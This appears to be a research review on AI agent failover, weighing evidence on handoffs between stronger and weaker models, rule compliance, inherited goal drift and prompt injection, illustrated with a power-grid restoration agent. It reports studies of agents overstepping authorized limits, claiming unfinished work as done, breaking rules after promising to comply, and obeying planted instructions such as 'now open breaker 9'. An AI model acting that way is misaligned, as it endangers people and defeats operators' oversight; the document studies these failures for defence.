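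Ganz and colleagues also tested 535 conversations in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time, so that nobody could complete the task before the last message. Haiku, finishing after Opus, recovered only 31% of the gap between the two models, compared with 86% when Opus finished after Haiku. On one group of these tasks, in which the model has to choose the right tool calls, Luna scored 73.3% alone but only 68.6% when it took over from Sol halfway. The difference is five tasks out of 105 and could be chance. An agent restoring a power network also gets new information from the control room and the equipment until the end, so these conversations may resemble its situation more closely than the software repairs do.

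### How far the first model has to get

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, looked for the point from which a weaker model can finish. Their weaker model was Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a workstation. They used two benchmarks: DeepSWE, with 113 long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a mixture of programming, scientific computing and system administration. They let a stronger model run to the end, went back to a chosen point in its run, and had Qwen continue from there. These are the percentages of tasks solved when Qwen received the full history:

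| First model | DeepSWE: alone | Switch at 30% | Switch at 75% | Terminal-Bench: alone | Switch at 30% | Switch at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 76.1 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 54.9 | 66.4 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 83.2 |

Qwen alone solved 29.2% of the DeepSWE tasks and 69.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. On DeepSWE, when Qwen took over from GLM-5.3 less than a third of the way through the run, it solved twice as many tasks as it did alone. On Terminal-Bench, an early switch helped much less, and when Qwen took over after the first 30% of Sol's run, it did worse than it did alone.

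Differences of a few points in these results mean little, because the paper gives two scores for GLM-5.3 working alone on DeepSWE at its highest effort setting, 61.1% in one comparison and 69.0% in another. Having Qwen continue from the 30% point lowered the score by almost eight points if the second figure is the baseline, but not at all if the first is. The discrepancy is too small to explain the large effects, such as the doubling of Qwen's score.

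Li and colleagues then examined runs in which Qwen failed from one switch point but succeeded from the next, to see what the stronger model had done in between. In one run, the task was to fit peaks in a spectrum whose horizontal axis was in unfamiliar units. Qwen used the wrong units when it took over early, but succeeded when it took over after Sol had worked out and checked the conversion. In another, GLM had traced a crash in a compression program to one part of the code. The program still didn't work, but Qwen could now rewrite that part.

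They derived three signs from such cases that a weaker model can take over: a working draft of the main product exists, somebody has run or tested it, and only local repair or checking remains. The signs make sense, although they come only from cases that ended in success. They also show a limit of the comparison with the power network. In programming, the difficult decisions tend to come early and the second half is mostly testing. But step 31 of a switching procedure is as dangerous as step 5, so being halfway through may not make the rest any easier.

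Li and colleagues trained a small model to recognise these signs while the stronger one works. It signalled a handoff 27–41% of the way through tasks on DeepSWE and 56–69% of the way through those on Terminal-Bench. In 12 of 22 combinations of models and benchmarks, the handoff improved accuracy or reduced it by less than 5% of its value. An operator can't postpone a cut-off until the detector signals a handoff, but could keep it running to see at any moment whether a failover would be likely to work. Nobody seems to have tried this. Relying on the stronger model to decide when to hand over is unreliable. When Li and colleagues told the stronger models to hand over once the signs were present, Sol handed over in all 113 tasks, GLM in six and Kimi in none.

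### What to pass on

The first table shows that a fallback which receives only the files does worse than one that also receives the history. With only the files, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with the first model's summary, and Luna took twice as many, apparently because they had to rediscover what the first model had already found.

KC and Budathoki (2026) focus on the effort of this rediscovery in *Handoff Debt*. They had the open model Qwen3.6-27B work on 75 SWE-bench tasks and interrupted it at up to three points in each: after its first edit to the program, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 half-finished projects. Three successors (Qwen itself, Gemma and Devstral) took over each project once with each of four views of the earlier work: the files only, the full log, a free-form summary, or a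 note with fixed headings, for a total of 2,172 takeovers. Because the successors are similar in size, the experiment shows the effect of the handoff format, not of a drop in ability.

With the files only, the median Qwen takeover needed 99 events, meaning actions by the model or results from its tools. With the full log it needed 41, and with either kind of note about 54. The pattern was the same for the other two successors. The effect on success was smaller. The full log raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 points, while the notes brought a statistically clear improvement only for Devstral. Extra steps are a minor problem for a programmer, but in a power network they take time while homes have no power. Each extra step also adds risk if the fallback investigates by operating the equipment instead of reading its status.

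The most worrying result is that a successor sometimes spoiled finished work. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first model had solved the problem before the interruption, so the successor only had to leave the solution alone. Devstral spoiled 14 of these solutions when it had only the files, and one when it had the free-form summary. A replacement that doesn't know why something was done may well undo it. In the half-restored network, a fallback without the history might return the temporarily switched breakers to their normal positions.

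KC and Budathoki found that some summary notes described the earlier work correctly but left out the exact test command or warning that the successor needed next. Some successors trusted the first model's interpretation and pursued an approach that failed, even though they had been instructed to treat the notes as evidence to check. The full log avoids these omissions, but the typical first prompt containing it was 87,000 characters, almost nine times as long as one with notes, and successors sometimes wasted effort separating old dead ends from useful results. In one case only the full log led to a solution, and in another only the note with fixed headings did.

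In the Claude results, the outgoing model wrote the best summary, but it can't write one after a sudden cut-off. In KC and Budathoki's structured note, though, software fills in several headings from the log, without a model: which files have changed, the last test command and its result. The harness could keep the same kind of record for the power network, listing every breaker position, the last command and whether a reply came back. The outgoing model has to write the rest, such as the reason for an unusual order of steps, before it is cut off.

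Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, studied the same choice for an agent's long-term memory. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, build memories from 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. Each model then answered questions using its own memories and the other's. With free-form notes, Llama's accuracy rose by 9.9 points when it used Qwen's notes instead of its own, and Qwen's fell by 13.3 points when it used Llama's. When the models instead filled in a fixed set of fields, using the other model's memories changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point at most.

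The notes failed mainly because the models that wrote them left out information. Goyal and Ray attribute 80% of the lost accuracy to the writing stage, and rewording the notes in the new model's style did not help. Qwen wrote the better notes. This is mildly encouraging for a failover, in which the stronger model has written the notes, but discouraging for the return, when the primary has to rely on the fallback's notes.

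Fixed fields can hold only what their designer foresaw, and Goyal and Ray designed theirs around the events in their own histories. A form with a field for each breaker would have no place for the swap of steps 27 and 31 unless someone had added one. Keeping the original history unchanged guards against such omissions. Rewriting the notes from the notes alone never restored accuracy to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases. Llama never did, because it reached its output limit each time, so a weak fallback may not be able to use this safeguard.

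Memory can also fail before the new model reads anything. Many agents find old records by converting text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looking for similar lists. If an agent changes its embedding model together with its main model, the old and new lists are not comparable. Goyal and Ray upgraded half of the records and got less than half of the improvement of a full upgrade. No error message appeared, because the old and new lists had the same length.

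The handoffs in these studies gave the second model more information than many real ones do. Ganz and colleagues passed on the first model's reasoning with the rest of the history, whereas after a refusal on Anthropic's platform the fallback can't read that reasoning. AgentBaton provides weak evidence that access to the reasoning helps. GLM and Kimi expose their reasoning, and when Qwen took over from them, it mostly did better with the full history in its context than with a log file of commands and results that it had to search. The difference was 13 points when it took over from Kimi at the 30% point on DeepSWE. Sol hides most of its reasoning, and when Qwen took over from Sol, the full history had no consistent advantage. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference in exposed reasoning explains these results, but GLM, Kimi and Sol also differ in many other ways.

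### The way back to the stronger model

The results reverse when the primary model returns and has to continue a weaker model's trajectory. On tasks that reached the switch, Opus solved 79.2% when it worked alone and 69.2% when it took over from Haiku with the full history. Sol solved 83.7% alone and 67.5% after Luna. The scores rose to 72.4% for Opus and 79.7% for Sol when they received the files without the history. Seeing the weaker model's wrong turns apparently makes the stronger model more likely to follow them. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its score by only about one point.

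For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and letting Opus start afresh was cheaper and more successful. An operator who has already moved twenty breakers can't start afresh. Li and colleagues tested a less drastic remedy, in which the stronger model receives the history as a file it can consult as needed. When GLM-5.3 replaced Qwen three quarters of the way through a run, it solved 38.9% of the DeepSWE tasks with the history in its context and 53.1% with the file.

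Outside programming, a stronger model was better able to recover from a weaker model's poor start. On 200 hard web-search questions, Sol recovered about 96% of its advantage over Luna after taking over from it. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, to study when to switch from a struggling weak model to a strong one. Switching when the weak model showed signs of trouble solved 159 of 274 tasks, while switching at a fixed step solved 137 at similar cost. Often, switching slightly earlier or later could work just as well.

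Each of these experiments switches models only once. After a real failover, the primary returns to a trajectory that it began and the fallback continued. It may identify the fallback's mistakes, but it may also treat the fallback's reasoning as its own, since the history may not mark the switch. Until somebody tests this, it is probably safer to give the returning primary its own history and a plain list of the fallback's actions, and to let it look up the fallback's explanations if it needs them.

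### Many agents on one fallback

Pandey and Singh tested whether the conversation history reaches the fallback. They ran 150 invented conversations five times each. In each conversation, the user mentioned a fact at the start, such as a preferred cuisine, and asked about it at the end, just as the primary (GPT-4o mini) failed. The fallback (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases when their software sent it the whole conversation, and in none when the software sent only the last message.

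The zero was guaranteed, because a model can't recall an invented fact it has never received. It doesn't measure how often real systems drop the history, and both models are old. The experiment does show that a model from another company can take over a plain text conversation of up to 11 messages with almost no loss, but it didn't include tool calls or unfinished actions.

The test software worked with five conversations at once, but with 100 the share of correct answers fell to about 28%, because the software kept all the histories in one shared store and parallel conversations overwrote one another. The fallback received pieces of other conversations and answered from them. Pandey and Singh fixed this by giving each conversation its own copy. A company that runs many agents through one failover service should test for this fault under full load, since an agent that received another network's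 history could send plausible commands to the wrong breakers.

The other accident was a retry storm. During development, the fallback was a free version of Google's Gemini with a limit of 15 requests per minute. All 100 conversations sent their requests to it at once, and it refused most of them. The refused conversations all waited exactly two seconds and tried again at the same moment. These repeated attempts kept the limit from resetting, and eventually the software that relayed the requests crashed. The standard remedy is to double the waiting time after each failure and add a random amount, so that the requests spread out. Pandey and Singh let the wait grow from about one second to at most 30 seconds.

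Their claim that this remedy is necessary and sufficient is too strong. They dropped Gemini from the final test because its limit was too low for 100 conversations, so they reported no successful run on the service where the storm had happened. Spreading requests out also doesn't add capacity. At 15 requests per minute, 100 agents need more than six minutes to take one step each. An operator with many agents has to reserve enough quota on the fallback for all of them, or decide beforehand which ones may use it.

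### Replaying old trajectories as a test

Operators can run a small version of these experiments on their own records. Khraishi and colleagues recommend running what they call a handoff regression before any planned change of model. The operator cuts off real past conversations at some point, lets the candidate fallback continue them, and compares the results with those the fallback gets when it handles the whole conversation. To estimate its loss from the switch, the operator would also compare the handoff results with the primary model's.

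For agents this is harder, because the next tool result depends on the last action. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a solution called mock replay. The new model works through a recorded investigation, such as one into a database fault, and receives the same tool results as the old model. Software then compares the two models' observations and conclusions at each step. Mock replay makes no calls to live systems and can run on dozens of old cases at once. It is reasonable where the agent only reads information.

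Once the agent changes things, the recording soon stops matching. *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured this by comparing two sequences of actions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). When a larger model continued its own run from an early point, the new sequence differed from the old one by 0.19, compared with 0.91 when a smaller model took over at that point. From a late point, the figures were 0.09 and 0.61. If a fallback closes a different breaker from the primary in step 21, it can't learn the result from the recorded reply, which is about the primary's breaker. Different actions aren't necessarily worse, but a recording can't show whether they are.

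The alternative is to recreate the situation at the moment of the switch. In *The Replay Gap*, software repeated the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment up to the switch, then let the new model act freely. Of 11,702 repeated actions, one returned a different code from the original. Software projects are easy to copy, but the operator of a power network would need a simulator good enough to respond to mistakes. Without one, the operator can still use a recording for a narrower test, in which the fallback model reads the history up to step 20, for example, and proposes step 21, and an engineer judges the proposal.

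### From repairing software to restoring power

Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming because every trial can start from the same point and tests show clearly whether the work succeeded. Researchers can therefore run thousands of takeovers without harming anyone. This is good evidence for comparing handoff formats, and some of the conclusions should carry over to other fields. In both model pairs, a weaker model did better with the stronger one's history than without it, and there is no obvious reason why this would be true only of software.

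The size of the operator's loss is much less likely to carry over. A programming agent can try something, see a test fail and undo it, and the final score ignores the detour. An agent that energises a power line while a crew is working on it can't undo the harm later. The final score also ignores how the agent reached its goal. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, one agent finds another scanner and a second uploads the file unscanned. A pass-or-fail test would rate them equally because both complete the task. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a fallback model follows such rules.

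In software, a fallback model can find nearly everything it needs in the files, if it reads them, whereas on a power grid it can't tell from a breaker's position that a crew is working farther down the line.

The timing of the switches probably makes the results look better, too. The researchers chose when to switch models based on how far the work had progressed. Real failovers, such as those caused by safety filters and rate limits, may instead cluster at unusual and difficult moments. If they do, the loss will be closer to the 22.9 points that Ganz and colleagues saw on long tasks than to their average.

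Averages also don't show which jobs fail. When KC and Budathoki gave Qwen the full log instead of the files alone, it solved 17 tasks it had otherwise failed, but failed six it had otherwise solved. A company that repairs thousands of bugs can accept those failures for a net gain of 11, but the operator of a single half-restored network would want to know beforehand whether the full log would make that one job fail.

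## Experiments on whether rules and unstated requirements survive the change

A fallback model may obey a rule in the prompt less reliably than the primary did, and it can only guess a rule that isn't written down anywhere. Researchers have studied both cases, though rarely by interrupting a task.

### Four kinds of specification gap

The agent restoring the power network could run into four kinds of specification gap.

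Training had made the primary model careful, so it rechecked the hot transformer before every step that would put load on it, although its instructions didn't require this.

*Unrecorded commitments.* The primary's plan to swap steps 27 and 31 existed only in its private reasoning. (A railway signalling computer can lose temporary speed limits in a restart in much the same way.)

Some instructions are worded to fit the primary model. For example, engineers who found that the primary stopped too readily might add "keep going until supply is back". A fallback that never had this tendency may take that as a reason to continue despite a warning.

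The duty engineer allowed the agent to depart from the written order if the equipment required it. The engineer had the primary model in mind, and nobody has decided whether the permission also applies to a weaker one.

Ambiguous wording can also lead both models into the same mistake, but that is a different problem from a gap that the primary filled and the fallback does not. The evidence on the four gaps is uneven:

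| Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unstated habits | Measured when one model version replaces another, but for single answers and not for agents |
| Unrecorded commitments | Only argued |
| Wording fitted to the primary | Partly measured: the same text affects different models differently |
| Silence about authority | Measured for models working alone, not across a switch |

### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

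In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts don't state. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. One requirement for the travel adviser was to remind users about visas. Each prompt stated ten requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

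In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as warning about bad weather. The primary's habit of taking a second look at a hot transformer is also conditional, so it belongs to the type that models are least likely to meet without being asked.

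Stronger models guessed more of the unstated requirements. OpenAI's o3-mini met 44.7% of them to this standard, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. The difference is modest and these models are now old, but the result is a reason to expect a weaker fallback to miss more unstated requirements.

Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-4o, and three of Llama 3. When one version replaced another, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that a reader could skim. Each replacement was a newer version of the same model. The study didn't include failover to a weaker model, possibly from another company, which is a bigger change and would probably reduce compliance more.

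Writing every requirement into the prompt works badly. As the researchers added requirements, the models followed each one less reliably, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. Accuracy fell most for the smaller Llama model, so a long list of precautions may overload the fallback model it is meant to help. Yang and colleagues had more success when they stated only the requirements the model tended to miss and left out those it met anyway. For a failover, this means testing which requirements the fallback misses when they are unstated, and giving it its own prompt.

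### Decisions that only the primary knew about

Nobody seems to have measured how often a handoff loses a commitment like the swapped steps. The concern is based on how the software works, since the fallback model usually can't read the primary model's reasoning.

Even a visible commitment can be lost because of a technical setting. Anthropic's server passes an interrupted answer to the fallback only if the harness receives answers as a stream, word by word. If the harness waits for complete answers, the fallback starts without the unfinished text, including any commitment in it such as "I will swap steps 27 and 31". Developers usually choose between these settings for reasons unrelated to failover.

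The missing experiment would be simple. A first model would make a decision at step 10 that matters only at step 30. Researchers would then remove the first model's reasoning and count how often a second model still acts correctly. Goyal and Ray found that most of the accuracy lost between models came from details the note-writer had left out, which suggests that the second model would do poorly.

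### The same rules on three models

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent obeys written rules equally well after a change of model. They wrote a persona for an office assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, along with a short memory of three times it had refused to cut corners. They loaded both onto three open-weight models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

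The test scenarios came from PACT, a benchmark in which an assistant in a regulated field has to choose between options, only some of which follow the rules. Kang and colleagues used one scenario from each of 12 fields. Each scenario appeared with every combination of pressure (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, or an argument that the rule doesn't apply) and prompt (the rules alone, or the rules with an explicit order to comply), which gave 96 items. Each of the three models worked through every item five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. The conditions were the normal setup, a repeat of it in a fresh session, a version without the persona and memory, and a version with an added notice about the change of model.

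In each three-turn run, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it the scenario, then challenged its decision. A separate model scored the strength of the agent's stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether its final choice complied with the policy.

| Model | Average stated commitment | Complied under pressure | Change due to persona and memory |
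|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 4.98 | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 4.94 | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM | 4.90 | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Running the same model again changed its compliance by at most 0.8 points. Gemma differed from GLM by 3.3 points and from DeepSeek by 2.5, and Kang and colleagues count both differences as real. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is doubtful, because its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek and GLM differed by only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs of the same model. Two models with the same compliance rate may still break different rules.

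A difference of three percentage points can matter in a long operation. If five of the remaining twenty steps put the agent under this kind of pressure, and its lapses were independent, GLM would break a rule at least once in about 27% of operations and Gemma in about 14%.

The study is weaker evidence about failover than its size suggests. Kang and colleagues reloaded an agent at the start of a task, so no model had to continue another's half-finished work. The three models also don't represent a strong primary and a weak fallback, and all 5,760 runs are variations on 12 stories. The results show that different models can behave differently under identical rules, but not how well a model follows those rules when it takes over after another model has completed twenty steps.

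### Asking the new model whether it will comply

In Kang and colleagues' experiment, every agent scored 4 or 5 for stated commitment to the rule in every run, even without the persona and memory. If an operator had asked each model whether it would follow the rule before letting it act, every model would have passed. Yet in 6.2% of GLM's normal runs, the agent made this commitment and then broke the rule.

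The check fails because the answer doesn't depend on what the model will go on to do. By Bayes' rule,

odds of compliance after a yes = odds before × P(yes, if it will comply) / P(yes, if it won't)

Both probabilities were 1 in this experiment, so the odds stay the same and the operator learns nothing. A harder question, such as asking the model to state the rule for the case at hand, might distinguish the models better, but Kang and colleagues didn't try one. It is safer to give the fallback an invented version of a difficult decision and see what it chooses. The operator has to do this before the cut-off, because there will be no time afterwards.

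A reminder didn't help either. In the fourth condition, the researchers told the agent that its infrastructure had recently changed, that its values had not, and that it should return to its documented identity if it noticed itself drifting. Compliance rose by 1.5 points for GLM and fell by 1.4 for Gemma and 0.6 for DeepSeek, all within the noise.

### Instructions written for another model

The last column of the table is relevant to prompts fitted to the primary model. The same persona and memory improved Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and did almost nothing for the other two models. Without them, Gemma would have been the least compliant of the three. An engineer who had tested the text only on Gemma would have concluded that it worked, but a failover to GLM would have removed the benefit even though the text stayed the same. Kang and colleagues hadn't written the text for Gemma in particular,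 so a prompt that engineers have adjusted to one model for months may lose more.

Engineers adjust prompts to suit a particular model, and model makers advise them to. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, and provides prompt text telling it to persist. For agents that ask for unnecessary approvals, the guide's advice includes removing lines from the prompt or from the agents' rules. A fallback that takes over mid-task therefore inherits instructions that encourage more persistence and less caution, in amounts chosen for a different model. Settings can also mislead because, as Anthropic warns, the amount of thinking behind an effort level such as "medium" can differ between models.

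*Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a Product Compass newsletter article, compares captured copies of the general instructions that Claude Code sends to each model. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 get a version about 70% shorter than before, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still get all 2,094 words, including rules such as not adding error handling. If a harness replaced Fable 5 with Haiku 4.5 and kept the short prompt, Haiku would lose rules that Anthropic still considers necessary for it. Switching to Opus 4.8 would not cause this problem, since it normally runs on the short version.

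Anthropic advises putting the fallback model's instructions in the newest message and leaving earlier messages unchanged, so that switching back to the original model doesn't cause an error.

### What the fallback may do

When nobody has said what the fallback may do, it has to infer the limits from the task. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested how much this matters using a single model, changing only how clearly the agent's purpose was defined and keeping the data and the pressure constant. The agent, which had to select people to email, contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when its purpose was specific and in 13 of 15 when it was vague. In all 30 runs, including those in which it emailed only permitted people, it made at least one database query that dropped a required restriction. An operator who watches what a fallback looks up and prepares could therefore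 get a warning before it acts.

A weaker model does not necessarily overstep more. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent can complete within its limits but that also offer a tempting shortcut. An agent drafting a follow-up email, for example, has the contact record it needs but could also search a manager's mailbox. The limits concern data, tools, the scope of the task and how long the agent goes on working, and they follow partly from professional norms that no text spells out. The researchers tested 13 models, with 25,207 runs in all. These are six of the models:

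| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped its limits | Completed the task without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Across the 13 models, the more capable ones overstepped their limits more often. Llama 4 Maverick stayed within its limits mostly because it got little done. But Ministral, which is small enough to be a cheap fallback, completed more tasks cleanly than Sonnet did. Size did not reliably predict overstepping within a family, since the largest Qwen model overstepped less than a Qwen model a tenth of its size.

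The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, because every task contained a temptation. Cao and colleagues also kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs with Qwen3.6-35B and Llama 3.3 70B involved overstepping, which may partly explain why Qwen3.6-35B has the highest rate. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in 70% of them. Every model worked alone from the start, so the study doesn't show whether a fallback treats a permission given to the primary as its own.

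Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allows a comparison between a primary model and one of its actual substitutes. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, with several other models, including Opus 5. It ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour.

| Behaviour | Which did better |
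|---|---|
| Not accepting claims of permission that it can't verify | Opus 5 |
| Waiting for human approval where an action requires it | Opus 5, slightly |
| Respecting explicit constraints | Mythos 5.1 |
| Not inventing the contents of files or messages | Mythos 5.1 |
| Not claiming to have finished work that it hasn't | Mythos 5.1 |

Switching from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 would therefore make unauthorized actions a little less likely but violations of written limits more likely. In the power network, the most dangerous difference may be that Opus 5 more often reports unfinished work as finished, since each step relies on the one before it. A smaller substitute would probably be worse in more respects. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is less aligned than the company's recent Opus and Mythos models, meaning that its behavior matches what its makers and users intend less closely.

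### Taking over a trajectory that has left its goal

A fallback reads its instructions together with a long record of what the previous model did, and the record may contradict the instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, created such a conflict in a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while emails and news reports urged it to favour environmentally friendly companies. No stock served both goals. The researchers measured the agent's drift at each step:

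drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in environmental stocks) / total budget

If the agent has invested the whole budget, this score is the share in the wrong stocks, so 0 means perfect adherence and 1 means the agent has abandoned its goal.

Newer models that ran the fund from the start kept drift near zero for 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, did not. Menon and colleagues then took one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs and had each newer model continue it for ten steps, repeating the test ten times. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

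In a harder version, the agent had to favour environmental stocks for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled those 32 steps and the next ten before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within the following ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the inherited environmental stocks. The equivalent in the power network would be a fallback that carries out steps 21 to 40 as written but leaves one of the primary's temporary breaker positions in place.

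The wording of the prompt explains part of the failure. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the budget included stocks already held, GPT-5-mini recovered fully, which it had struggled to do without that sentence. The other models improved little or not at all. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote the goal in the system prompt after a model had spent 15 steps pursuing the old one. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal. An operator who plans to restrict a fallback model by editing its system prompt should first check that the model follows the new instructions.

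A simple test of whether a model obeys its system prompt would not have identified the models that resisted drift. Menon and colleagues gave each model a system prompt with one goal and a user message with the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt more often than most of the others, yet it was among the models that drifted most readily. Drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure.

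In all these takeovers, a stronger model followed a weaker one. They are therefore evidence about fail-back, when the primary returns to work that the fallback may have led astray, but not about failover, when a weaker model follows a stronger one. In a failover, the primary is less likely to have drifted, and its good example may keep the fallback on course, as the higher task scores after a handoff from a stronger model suggest. But if the primary has gone wrong, or has departed from the procedure for a reason the fallback can't see, a weaker model seems less likely to put things right, since GPT-4o-mini failed to keep to the goal even in its own run.

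Anthropic's audits of its own models include a related measure. The investigating model inserts harmful turns into the conversation as though the tested model had written them, and a judge scores what the tested model does next. Opus 5, a usual substitute for Mythos 5.1, was slightly less susceptible than Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 were more susceptible than both. In some of these tests the investigator also planted private reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do.

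Shortening the history may not remove its influence. *ContextEcho* (2026) gave 23 models long programming transcripts they had not produced, and found that some moved away from their usual manner as assistants, in a few cases almost immediately. Replacing the transcript with a summary did not reliably restore that manner. The benchmark measures tone and self-description, which matter less here than rules, but developers whose harness uses a summary to keep the earlier history from influencing the fallback model should test that it does.

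### Malicious instructions in tool output

An attacker can plant a sentence such as "now open breaker 9" in a log, web page or email that an agent reads, hoping the model will treat it as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Operators rely on the model to ignore such text, usually without writing a rule about it, so resistance to injection is another unstated requirement, and a failover can weaken it.

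One common switch is from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. According to Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5's system card reports that, in programming tasks, attackers who adapted their text to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Both rates are low, but the rate for Opus 4.8 is about five times as high, and attackers can keep trying.

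Published results for later models show the same order in less detail. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark, which puts it ahead of both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5, one of its substitutes, on every injection test. However, a model that resists an attacker's text may still comply with a user's harmful request. In agent tests without Anthropic's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's strongest public model, but it has the same two substitutes, so operators who move to it still depend on the older models' resistance to injection.

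The average rates probably understate the danger, because an attack can cause the switch. When traces of an intruder in a log trigger the change from Fable to Opus 4.8, Opus also reads any instructions the intruder left there. An attacker who knows this could include suspicious-looking commands to bring in the weaker model. Operators can measure their exposure by adding a harmless instruction to copies of old logs, such as a request to read one extra meter, and counting how often each model follows it.

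## The probability theory of two systems failing together

If two models each fail on one input in 250, they will usually both fail on the same input more often than the one in about 60,000 that multiplying the figures gives. Some inputs are harder than others, and both models tend to fail on the hard ones. Designers of critical software once hoped to make joint failures that rare by having separate teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why multiplying the failure rates is usually wrong, even if the teams never communicate.

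### Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

In the model, both the next input and the program a team will write are random. Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs the team might have written. The difficulty function t(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with four possible programs, which a team would write with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The first three fail on a certain input and the last handles it correctly, so the difficulty of that input is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7.

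Suppose two teams each write a program. For any given input, the two draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability t(x) × t(x). The probability for an unknown input is the average of this over all inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. If E stands for that average,

P(both fail) = E[t²]

The variance of t, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, equals E[t²] − (E[t])². Therefore

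P(both fail) = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The first term is what simple multiplication gives. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. Otherwise, the average pair fails together more often than multiplication predicts.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with t = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with t = 0.3:

E[t] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00399

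(E[t])² = 0.000016

E[t²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.00090

Both systems fail on about one input in 1,100, which is 57 times as often as if their failures were independent. The second system is still worth having, because the pair fails less than a quarter as often as one system alone. But once the first system has failed, the second fails with probability 0.00090 / 0.00399, or about 23%, compared with 0.4% over all inputs. The probability is higher because a failure is evidence that the input is hard. In this example, three quarters of a system's failures happen on the hard 1% of inputs.

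The failures are dependent because difficulty varies between inputs, not because it is high. If every input had a difficulty of 0.3, both systems would fail often, but their failures would be independent.

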